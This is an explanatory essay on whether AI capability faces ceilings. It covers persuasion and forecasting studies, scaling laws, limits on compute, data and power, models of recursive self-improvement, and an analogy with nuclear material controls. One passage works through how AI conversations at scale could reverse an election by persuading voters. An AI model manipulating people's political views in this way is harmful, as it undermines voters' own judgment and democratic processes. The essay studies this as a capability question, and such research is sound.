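Some subjects are noisier than others, and sport is a poor guide to how much anyone can predict about world affairs. A 2010 study by Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves and colleagues found that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, were only 3% more accurate than simple statistical models on American football and 6% on cinema takings. Astral Codex Ten replies that sports leagues deliberately keep their teams evenly matched. On sports, the markets' Brier score was only 0.04 better than guessing 50% every time. On the forecasting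 site Metaculus, where most questions are about world affairs, professional forecasters beat a similar baseline by 0.13.

An opponent can deliberately limit how much intelligence helps. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random will break even on average against anyone, including a superintelligence. People are bad at choosing at random, so a more intelligent opponent could still find patterns in their choices and win.

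### Questions that need slow experiments

Some tasks, such as testing a drug, limit how quickly a result can be reached without limiting the final result. Suppose 10% of patients with a heart condition die within five years, and a new drug cuts this to 8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of evidence, researchers need about 3,200 patients in each of two groups. They also have to follow the patients for five years, because no amount of intelligence can reveal the deaths early.

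Intelligence can still make the trial smaller or shorter. If a better designer found a drug that cut deaths to 5%, about 430 patients per group would be enough. With about 2,300 per group, researchers could detect the benefit after one year, provided it appeared evenly over time. But they would miss any harm that took four years to develop.

Society also limits experiments. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that new knowledge about medicine or economic policy will probably require experiments on people and organisations, and that societies will not and should not let AI developers expand these rapidly.

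### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists use the term "marginal returns" for the extra output from one more unit of an input. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, applied it to intelligence in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and he suggests asking in the same way what else a task needs once intelligence is plentiful. He lists five limiting factors:

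- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals and machines take time to respond, however quickly a scientist thinks.
- **The need for data.** Particle physicists have many clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people and computers can today.
- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and public opposition can stop a technology that works.
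- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Suppose a research project takes six months of thinking and six months of waiting for experiments. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the project takes 6.6 months. If AI makes the thinking a thousand times faster, the project still takes just over six months. Faster thinking alone can never make the project more than twice as fast.

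Amodei nevertheless expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. In the model, a tenfold gain is possible only if unavoidable waiting makes up at most a tenth of current research time. He believes that AI will gradually find ways around the other factors, for example by designing better experiments and running more of them at once. He also argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work. He also points to CRISPR, the bacterial defence system now used to edit genes. Biologists had known of it since the 1980s but took about 25 years to see that use for it. This shows that some past delays were failures of insight, but not that nine tenths of the time was avoidable. Amodei presents the tenfold figure as an informed guess.

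### The claim about forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people already perform close to the limit on many important tasks. They argue that AI overtook people at chess because people calculate slowly, and that this kind of speed is irrelevant in most areas. In those areas, they say, much of the remaining error is irreducible, like the noise term in the Brier score, and "human performance is essentially near that limit".

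They make two testable predictions. The first is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and use simple automated tools. The second is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. They admit that the predictions need to be more precise, since it isn't clear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as impatience.

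### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test so far of AI persuasion against experts. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with either a person or an AI model, without being told which, and rated it again. The researchers compared the results with those of people who chatted about something non-political.

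To encourage the human experts, the researchers let the debaters choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of research, and offered up to £1,000 to the most persuasive people in most groups. The table shows the shift in opinion in percentage points.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
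| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Afterwards, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours practising with the AI that had beaten them and studying what it would have said in their place. They did not improve significantly. No individual persuader had a higher estimated effect than AI's average.

The AI tied with the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Under these limits, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

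The researchers also measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any of it to Save the Children after a conversation with AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

These results refute the idea that trained people are close to the limit of persuasion in text conversations with strangers. They also weaken the reasoning behind it, because Narayanan and Kapoor treated speed as irrelevant to most tasks, and speed seems to account for AI's whole advantage in this task.

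The study does not refute a narrower form of their prediction. The prediction concerned people acting against their own interests, and its proponents had already objected to an earlier test in which participants could give up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly. The same objection applies to a £1 bonus. Nobody in the study talked a participant into anything dangerous or seriously costly. The prediction also allowed people simple tools, but the researchers disabled copying and pasting and stopped persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. A canvasser with a file of prepared answers might have done better. Hackenburg and colleagues add that people might be more persuasive in speech or with someone who already trusts them.

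Two earlier studies suggest that larger models alone would add little persuasive power. *Scaling Language Model Size Yields Diminishing Returns for Single-Message Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested single messages from 24 models on about 26,000 people. The best models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Once the researchers accounted for whether a message was coherent and on topic, size made no significant difference. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) tested conversations with 19 models on about 77,000 people. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%, both larger gains than those from increasing model size.

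Persuasion may therefore have a low ceiling for a single message and a higher one for a conversation, in which AI can answer every objection immediately. The effects also fade. Five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. After four and a half months, the researchers found no effect on a new decision to donate.

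### Forecasting

AI has improved quickly at forecasting, but there is less evidence that it has passed the best human forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that in October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.101 on the ForecastBench test, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

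By July the gap on ForecastBench had nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If the best of them, made by the company Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The institute acknowledges a serious weakness in this comparison. It last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024, and it estimates statistically how they would have done on later questions.

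*Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams do better. It also notes that when GPT-4.5 was given prediction-market prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. A system that copies the market can at best match it, and nobody has checked how much the top systems copy it. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but both objections are sound. The objection about teams matters most here because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was specifically about teams.

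Live competition avoids the problem of an old baseline. In the Metaculus Cup, people and AI systems forecast the same events over several months. The best bot tracked in *AI forecasting in 2026* came 37th in summer 2025. An AI system made by Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On 5 September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the summer Cup, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

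Luck has a large effect on who wins a tournament with hundreds of entrants and only about fifty questions. Preseen's system was 40th partway through the summer. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, calls such tournaments "exhibition results". He now thinks AI is close to human performance, mainly because it can do a week of human research in half an hour. But experts cited in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* think AI remains worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

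The forecasting prediction therefore still stands, since it allows for AI to equal the best individual forecasters. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to the essay, says that the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already been falsified or soon will be. The forecasting prediction may soon be falsified, but the evidence does not yet show that it has been. A fair test would compare AI with practised teams using ordinary software, on new questions about world affairs, with neither side seeing market prices.

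Estimates of how far AI could surpass people at forecasting are guesswork. On a scale where an average person scores 0 and a perfect forecaster 100, Astral Codex Ten puts professional forecasters at 35 and the world's best team at 40 to 50. Comparisons with past progress in prediction markets, forecasting teams and chess give possible ceilings of 56, 65 and 85. If a prediction market gave a 50% chance to an event that later happened, systems at those ceilings would on average have given it 54%, 56% and 62%.

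The lowest of these ceilings is only modestly above the best people, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. We should soon be able to tell whether they are right. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the best systems scored about 31 in July 2026 and that AI gains 0.9 points a month. At that rate, AI would pass the professionals around the end of 2026 and reach 56 in late 2028. If progress stopped near 40 instead, it would be good evidence for a ceiling close to human level.

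Narayanan and Kapoor do not seem to have replied to these results. *At a glance*, a list of their main essays up to September 2026, does not include one about the results. In his July 2026 keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology), Narayanan defends the general framework as correct unless a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurs.

### Why a low ceiling on one task does not limit power

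A system that is no better than an expert at a task may still do it far more often. The AI forecast that Astral Codex Ten bought took five minutes and cost $8, while a team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, according to the Hindustan Times. Many people can find a mispriced bet, but a machine can look for them in hundreds of markets every week. (The developer told Astral Codex Ten that he could not repeat the feat, because his AI had already taken the easy money.)

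The same applies to persuasion. Suppose 10 million people vote in an election and the winner leads by one percentage point, or 100,000 votes. Just over 50,000 people changing sides would reverse the result. If one conversation in a hundred changed a vote, a campaign would need about 5 million conversations. At 14 minutes each, these would take one person nearly 600 years of full-time work. AI could hold them all in a few weeks. Finding 5 million people willing to talk for 14 minutes would be harder, and Hackenburg and colleagues also consider this a major obstacle outside a paid study.

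Small advantages add up when a contest repeats. Someone with a 54% chance of winning each even-money bet has a 79% chance of winning more than half of 101 bets, and a 99.4% chance of winning more than half of 1,001. If they stake 8% of their money each time, a typical run of 1,000 bets multiplies it about 25-fold. These figures assume that the bets are independent and that rivals don't adapt. Rivals with similar AI would remove much of the advantage, so who has access to the best systems can matter more than how far those systems outperform people.

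Power also comes from combining abilities and choosing where to use them. A system that could predict the weather only two weeks ahead could still design better flood defences, and one that forecast elections no better than a good team could still be far better than people at mathematics or finding software faults. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves separate capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They want to use measures such as restricted access, monitoring and automatic shut-offs to keep AI systems from gaining too much power. These measures may work, but their success depends on institutions, and a low ceiling on forecasting or persuasion would not ensure it.

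Low ceilings would limit power much more if they applied to most of the tasks that confer it. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that many such tasks have low ceilings, but they name only two, persuasion and forecasting. AI has already gone well past experts in one form of persuasion and has caught up with the best individual forecasters within about a year. The case for a general ceiling near human level would need examples that have held up better, from fields such as military strategy, engineering and scientific research.

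## How compute, data and algorithms could run short

Even on tasks where AI could far outperform the best people, developers need more compute, more data or new algorithms to build systems that do so. If any of these runs short, progress could stop at any level, including one close to human level. That ceiling would last only until somebody found more of the scarce input or a way to manage with less.

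### Scaling laws

The best evidence on how the inputs combine comes from scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. These relate a model's loss to its size and to the compute and data that went into it. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in text it hasn't seen. Genewein and colleagues note that performance often follows an approximate power law. For compute, it looks like this:

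L = E + k × C^(−a)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the loss that remains however much compute developers use, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. The constants k and a come from experiments. If a is 0.15, close to the value implied by 2022 work by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, every hundredfold increase in compute halves the avoidable part of the loss. The table applies this to an invented model with a loss of 2.0, of which 1.7 is unavoidable.

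| Compute | Avoidable loss | Total loss | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 2.000 | 13.5% |
| 100 | 0.150 | 1.850 | 15.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.075 | 1.775 | 16.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.038 | 1.738 | 17.6% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.700 | 18.3% |

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that these diminishing returns will make AI models converge. Even a company that scales up exponentially faster than its rivals would eventually have little advantage. In the table, a company with a hundred times its rival's compute starts with a loss 0.15 lower. Once both have 10,000 times more compute, the difference is less than 0.04.

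This argument is weakest where it infers capability from loss. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on solving a hard problem, and the probability a model assigns to the right answer rises from 1% to 99%. Its average loss falls by only 0.005, although it can now solve the problem. Gundlach and colleagues give reasons to think that loss does track important capabilities, but their model covers only training to predict a fixed body of text, and developers now also use reinforcement learning.

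Scaling laws also show how to divide compute between a larger model and more data. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of training text. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used about the same compute but had four times as many parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

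"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) implies that a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the best use of a budget of C FLOP is a model with N parameters, where C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N². For 10²⁶ FLOP, that means about 0.9 trillion parameters and 18 trillion tokens. Both numbers grow with the square root of compute, so they rise tenfold when compute rises a hundredfold.

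### Multiplying the growth rates

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold each year. They multiply factors of 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms, because each improvement increases the effect of the others. If a company spends twice as much on chips at half the price, and its methods need half the compute, it has eight times the effective compute.

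The two hardware factors are fairly well established. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses 1.3 a year instead of 1.5 for cheaper hardware, which makes only a fourfold difference over a decade. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an Epoch AI finding that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. That is close to the 3.75-fold growth a year that comes from multiplying Genewein and colleagues' factors for hardware and spending.

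Published estimates of algorithmic progress vary far more, by about a factor of ten according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). The figure of threefold a year comes partly from image recognition, where researchers tracked how much compute it took to match AlexNet, a 2012 system. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compared models across 38 tests and produced the sixfold estimate that Genewein and colleagues also cite.

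Algorithmic progress is hard to estimate partly because it is unclear what should count as an algorithm. A better training method lets a model reach a given score with less compute, but so do better training data and training on questions that resemble the test. An estimate that includes all these gains will be higher than one that includes only improvements in the training method.

The three factors also depend on each other. A shortage of compute would probably slow algorithmic progress, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites another Epoch AI finding, that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments.

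### Money, power and memory

The first limit on compute is money. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute for a frontier training run already costs about $500 million, and the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion. If the cost rose 2.5-fold a year from $500 million, a run would cost about $50 billion after five years and $4.8 trillion after ten.

Total spending has less room to grow. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026). Most of this is for data centres and chips, though not all of it is for AI. The table extends the total at two growth rates. For comparison, the world produces roughly $120 trillion of goods and services a year.

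| Year | Growing 2.5-fold a year | Growing 77% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | $0.7 trillion |
| 2028 | $4.5 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
| 2030 | $28 trillion | $7.1 trillion |
| 2032 | $177 trillion | $22 trillion |

The 2.5-fold rate becomes implausible before 2030 and impossible by 2032. Growth of 77% could last a few years longer, but only if AI earned enough to pay for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that many companies are struggling to adopt AI and that investors could cut back sharply if revenue is lower than expected, which would create "a potential ceiling on capability progress".

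That ceiling would slow growth but not stop it. If spending stopped growing but the other two trends continued, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year, or more than three-millionfold in a decade. If all three trends continued, the increase over the decade would be about ten thousand times larger. The 4.5-fold estimate is probably too high, because flat spending would leave researchers with less additional compute for experiments.

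Growth in the largest training runs may slow even while spending continues. In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman said training compute had been growing about fivefold a year, partly because developers were making runs longer. They expected growth of 2.5- to 3-fold a year if runs stopped getting longer.

Training runs can't usefully keep getting longer, because a company that starts later can use better chips and methods. Suppose a run must keep using the chips and methods available when it began, and effective compute grows tenfold a year. For a fixed finishing date, total effective compute is then greatest if the run lasts 1/ln 10 of a year, or about five months. Starting earlier would add training time, but the older chips and methods would more than cancel the gain.

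Sevilla and Edelman still thought a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP likely by the end of the decade. That is 200 times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used for Grok 4, released in July 2025. If compute grew threefold a year, developers would reach 10²⁹ FLOP in the spring of 2030. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, they would reach it in 2031. Their forecast is therefore consistent with only a mild slowdown.

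Electricity could become scarce at about the same time. *But won't we run out of data*, another page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that leading AI hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year. If computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, electricity use would therefore grow about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, if the world's total electricity supply stayed the same, AI's share would rise from the 0.1–0.3% that Davidson and colleagues estimated in early 2025 to 10–30% by about 2030. Power stations and grid connections take years to build, so a shortage of power may well slow the expansion before then.

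More processors help less if memory can't keep up. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but it can fetch only about 3.4 × 10¹² bytes a second from its memory. To stay fully busy, it has to perform about 300 operations on every byte it fetches. A model answering a single user performs about one operation per byte, so the chip would be idle more than 99% of the time. Operators therefore serve many users together, so that the chip can use each fetched byte many times. Genewein and colleagues warn that as models grow, moving data within and between chips could take up most of the time and produce diminishing returns. The fast memory that AI chips need also comes from only three large manufacturers, so a memory shortage can hold back chip production even when there are enough processors.

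### Running out of text

Genewein and colleagues cite a 2024 forecast by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues that developers will use up the supply of high-quality human text later this decade. Villalobos and colleagues estimate the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on all 300 trillion tokens would have 15 trillion parameters and need 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 54 times Grok 4's compute. If training compute grows 2.5- to 3-fold a year, developers will reach that amount in 2029, when the limited stock of tokens would begin to matter. The date would be 2027 for the low estimate of the stock and 2031 or 2032 for the high one. Under the same rule, a run of 10²⁹ FLOP would use almost 600 trillion tokens, about twice the central estimate.

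These dates are rough. Developers often train a smaller model on more text than the rule suggests, because small models are cheaper to run, and this uses up text sooner. But much of the compute for recent models goes into reinforcement learning, which needs little new human text.

Models could write their own training data, but the text gets worse when each model is trained on the previous one's output, as Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024. Suppose a rare word appears once in every 1,000 words on average, and a model generates 1,000 words to train its successor. The word has a 37% chance of not appearing at all, in which case the successor can't learn it or pass it on. Over many generations, unusual words and facts disappear and the output becomes more uniform.

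Developers can avoid degeneration by adding information at each step. They can keep the original human text alongside the model-generated text, or have a program check the model's answers and discard the wrong ones. They can also let a model spend a long time on each problem, then train its successor to produce the improved answer directly. Genewein and colleagues compare this to how AlphaZero learned from its own searches. Because millions of people use AI systems every day, this method could supply many answers slightly better than those a model could produce without the extra time.

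Simulation can also produce data. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, for example, learned from a very large set of automatically generated tasks in a virtual world. Each task had simple rules, but other agents in the same world made many of the tasks difficult. In fields with good simulators, developers can make up for a shortage of data by using more compute, so the limits on money and electricity become more important. The shortage of data remains in fields without simulators or automatic checks, such as management or politics.

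*But won't we run out of data* argues that a shortage would last only until somebody invented more efficient methods. People learn from far less data than AI models do and run on about 100 watts, so it must be possible to make AI much more efficient. This is a good argument against a permanent ceiling on data or power, but it doesn't show how long the invention would take. People have known since AI research began how efficiently children learn, and nobody has yet built a machine that learns language from as little data.

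### When ideas get harder to find

Algorithms can't run out in the way that text can, but each improvement may take more work than the last. The usual example is chipmaking, where the number of researchers has risen 18-fold since the 1970s. AI research has already used up some easy gains. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and data.

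Tadepalli models this with a standard equation from the economics of growth:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of AI technology, R is the amount of research and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is less than 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If R is fixed and β is positive, the growth rate of A falls steadily.

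AI can change this by doing the research itself. Better algorithms then let the same chips do more research, which improves the algorithms further. Whether progress speeds up depends on r, the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. If AI does all the research and nobody duplicates work, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last when r is above 1. The table shows what happens for three values of r under these assumptions if the first doubling takes a year.

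| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2.3 years | about 2,000 years |
| 1.07 | 11.5 months | 8 months |
| 2.52 | 8 months | 8 days |

These values are Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07 and the two ends of its 95% interval. The available data therefore fit anything from almost complete stagnation to an explosion.

AI must also learn to do more kinds of research work, since the tasks that only people can do become the bottleneck. Under Tadepalli's assumption about how well one task can substitute for another, automating half of all research tasks would raise research output at most sixfold, even with unlimited compute, and automating 90% would raise it at most about 370-fold. In this model, many copies of a weak researcher cannot replace a strong one. Tadepalli's example is that no number of first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led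 the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli ran many simulations with uncertain inputs, and in 49% of them progress kept accelerating with no additional chips or human researchers. Efficiency was the weaker of the two requirements in 80% of the runs. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. These results mainly show how much depends on one poorly known growth rate. The model also leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so it may overstate how far research can progress on a fixed stock of chips.

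### AI research by AI

The companies' own figures suggest that AI already does much of their routine research work. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

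All these measures come from companies with a stake in the result, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the 26% figure. Even if that figure is right, it implies only a limited acceleration so far. If 26% were the share of tasks that AI could do in Tadepalli's model, research output could be at most 2.2 times what people would achieve alone.

AI agents also still need people. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed human intervention. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish how often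 this happens, but they suggest that judging which results are worth having is harder to automate than writing code.

Recursive self-improvement mainly changes how soon AI reaches a ceiling. AI systems doing research might get past the ceilings of silicon chips or neural networks by finding replacements for them, but human researchers could eventually find the same replacements.

Each cycle of the process also takes time. Ord shows that many economic models overlook this because they treat improvement as continuous. Suppose capability starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate equal to its square. In a continuous model, it becomes infinite after one year. If the improvements arrive once a year instead, capability goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806. Growth is still extraordinarily fast, but capability never becomes infinite.

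Growth becomes infinite only if the cycles shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time, as in Solomonoff's toy model, where each takes half as long as the last. If they shorten more slowly, with the nth cycle taking 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), growth stays finite, and only about 80 cycles are complete after five years. At present, a cycle can't be shorter than a training run, which takes several months. Ord suggests requiring frontier developers to report how long their improvement cycles take, since a sharp fall would be an early sign of rapid acceleration.

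### Earlier reports of a wall

People have often claimed that AI progress was about to stop. In March 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, and OpenAI released GPT-4 a year later. In November 2024, Reuters and other news organisations reported that the leading companies were getting disappointing results from larger training runs. Checking such claims requires a measure that still works after individual tests become too easy.

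Ho and colleagues built one by assuming that every model has a capability C and every test has a difficulty D. A model scores 50% on a test when C equals D, and its score rises along an S-shaped curve as C increases. The method can compare two models that took different tests, as long as other models connect those tests. Using 179 models, they found that the highest capability rose almost linearly over time up to GPT-5 in 2025. Epoch AI uses the method in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The table combines values from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

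| Model | Date | Index | Points a year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

The index rose by 16.5 points in the 21 months before December 2024 and by about 25 in the 21 months after. It was therefore wrong to conclude from the 2024 reports that AI progress as a whole was ending.

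The reports were partly right, however, because returns from training ever larger models on human text did become less attractive. Developers turned to reinforcement learning and to letting models reason for longer before answering. This fits the view that particular technologies have ceilings and that researchers often find replacements, though it doesn't guarantee that they will find the next one in time.

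The index also helps check claims about recursive self-improvement. Ho and colleagues designed their method partly to detect a sudden acceleration, but Epoch AI's data up to September 2026 show fairly steady growth of about 14 points a year since September 2024. If AI systems are making research much faster, the effect is not yet visible, or rising difficulty is cancelling it out. The index is limited because it reduces many different abilities to one number and does not account for what each gain cost.

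### The case for a slowdown from 2027

In a series of essays, Toby Ord has developed the strongest current argument for a slowdown. It centers on the cost of the two methods that have driven recent progress, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing the model's scores on a mathematics competition. Giving o1 100 times more compute to answer each question raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, he calculated, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from giving the model 100 times more compute to answer.

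Scaling up reinforcement learning nevertheless took little extra compute at first, because developers began by doing so little of it. If it uses 1% as much compute as the rest of training, increasing it tenfold raises total compute by only 9%. Once it uses as much as the rest of training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Training on synthetic tasks already uses as much compute as training on text, so the period when reinforcement learning could be scaled up with little extra compute is probably over.

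Longer reasoning is expensive in a different way, because the user pays for it on every task. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used a chart from METR to estimate what AI systems cost per hour of the human work they replace. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take people 45 minutes, but about $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, roughly the cost of a software engineer. OpenAI's o3 cost about $350 an hour on tasks at the limit of its ability, where it failed half the time. If this pattern continues, METR's time horizons will increasingly measure what AI can do regardless of cost. Ord calls the evidence moderate. The chart covered few models, and the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates that may have been several times too high.

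Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of Ord's argument but disputes its two main numbers. The o1 charts had few data points and no figures on the compute axis, and better methods can change the result greatly. In one study, an improved form of reinforcement learning gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as an older form, though at a much smaller scale than o1. Ord's cost estimates also cover only models that were the best available at release, while the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year.

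Falling costs are a good reason to doubt that advanced AI will remain too expensive to use, but a weaker reason to doubt that progress at the frontier will slow, because a company that wants a new capability must pay for it before its cost falls. Progress at the frontier therefore depends on how much more companies can afford to spend, and their spending cannot keep growing 2.5-fold a year far beyond 2028.

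In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026", partly because a large amount of new compute was about to become available. The rapid progress of 2026 is therefore consistent with his forecast. If he is right, the Epoch Capabilities Index should rise by clearly less than 14 points a year from 2027, even as companies spend more. If the index keeps its pace without a further surge in spending, better algorithms will have sustained it.

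## Why nuclear weapons could be controlled through their materials

Governments can deliberately create shortages of an input. They have controlled fissile material for more than half a century, and this has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons because making the material is much harder than finding uranium ore or learning the physics. Some people now want to control AI chips in a similar way.

### Common ore, rare material

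Uranium is about as common in the Earth's crust as tin, and mines produce more than 50,000 tonnes a year. But almost all of it is the wrong isotope for a weapon (isotopes are atoms of the same element with different masses). According to the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and only about 0.7% uranium-235, the fissile isotope.

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Uranium-235 and the more common uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so enrichment plants have to separate them by mass, which differs by about 1%. Most modern plants use fast-spinning gas centrifuges. Each one separates the isotopes only slightly, so a plant needs hundreds or thousands. The IAEA classes uranium as highly enriched once uranium-235 reaches 20%. Most power stations use fuel below 5%.

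Most of the sorting in uranium enrichment comes early. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. If a plant keeps all 7, it has to remove about 965 of the other atoms to reach 20% uranium-235, but only about 27 more to reach 90%, roughly the level used in weapons. A country with a stock of partly enriched uranium therefore has much less sorting left to do.

Plutonium exists in nature only in traces, so countries have to make it in reactors. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it turns into plutonium-239 after two radioactive decays. The plutonium is mixed with highly radioactive waste in the spent fuel, so separating it, which is called reprocessing, requires a chemical plant with thick shielding and remotely operated equipment.

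Both routes to fissile material are expensive. The Manhattan Project spent about $2 billion. More than 80% of that went to the sites that produced the material, and only about 4% went to the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the bombs.

Production is also hard to hide, though not as hard as it once was. Reactors give off heat, and early enrichment plants were enormous and used huge amounts of electricity. Centrifuge plants are much smaller and use far less. Iran built one inside a mountain at Fordow, but Western intelligence agencies found it, and their governments revealed it in 2009. Even a small plant needs many specialised parts, so investigators can sometimes find it by tracing its purchases.

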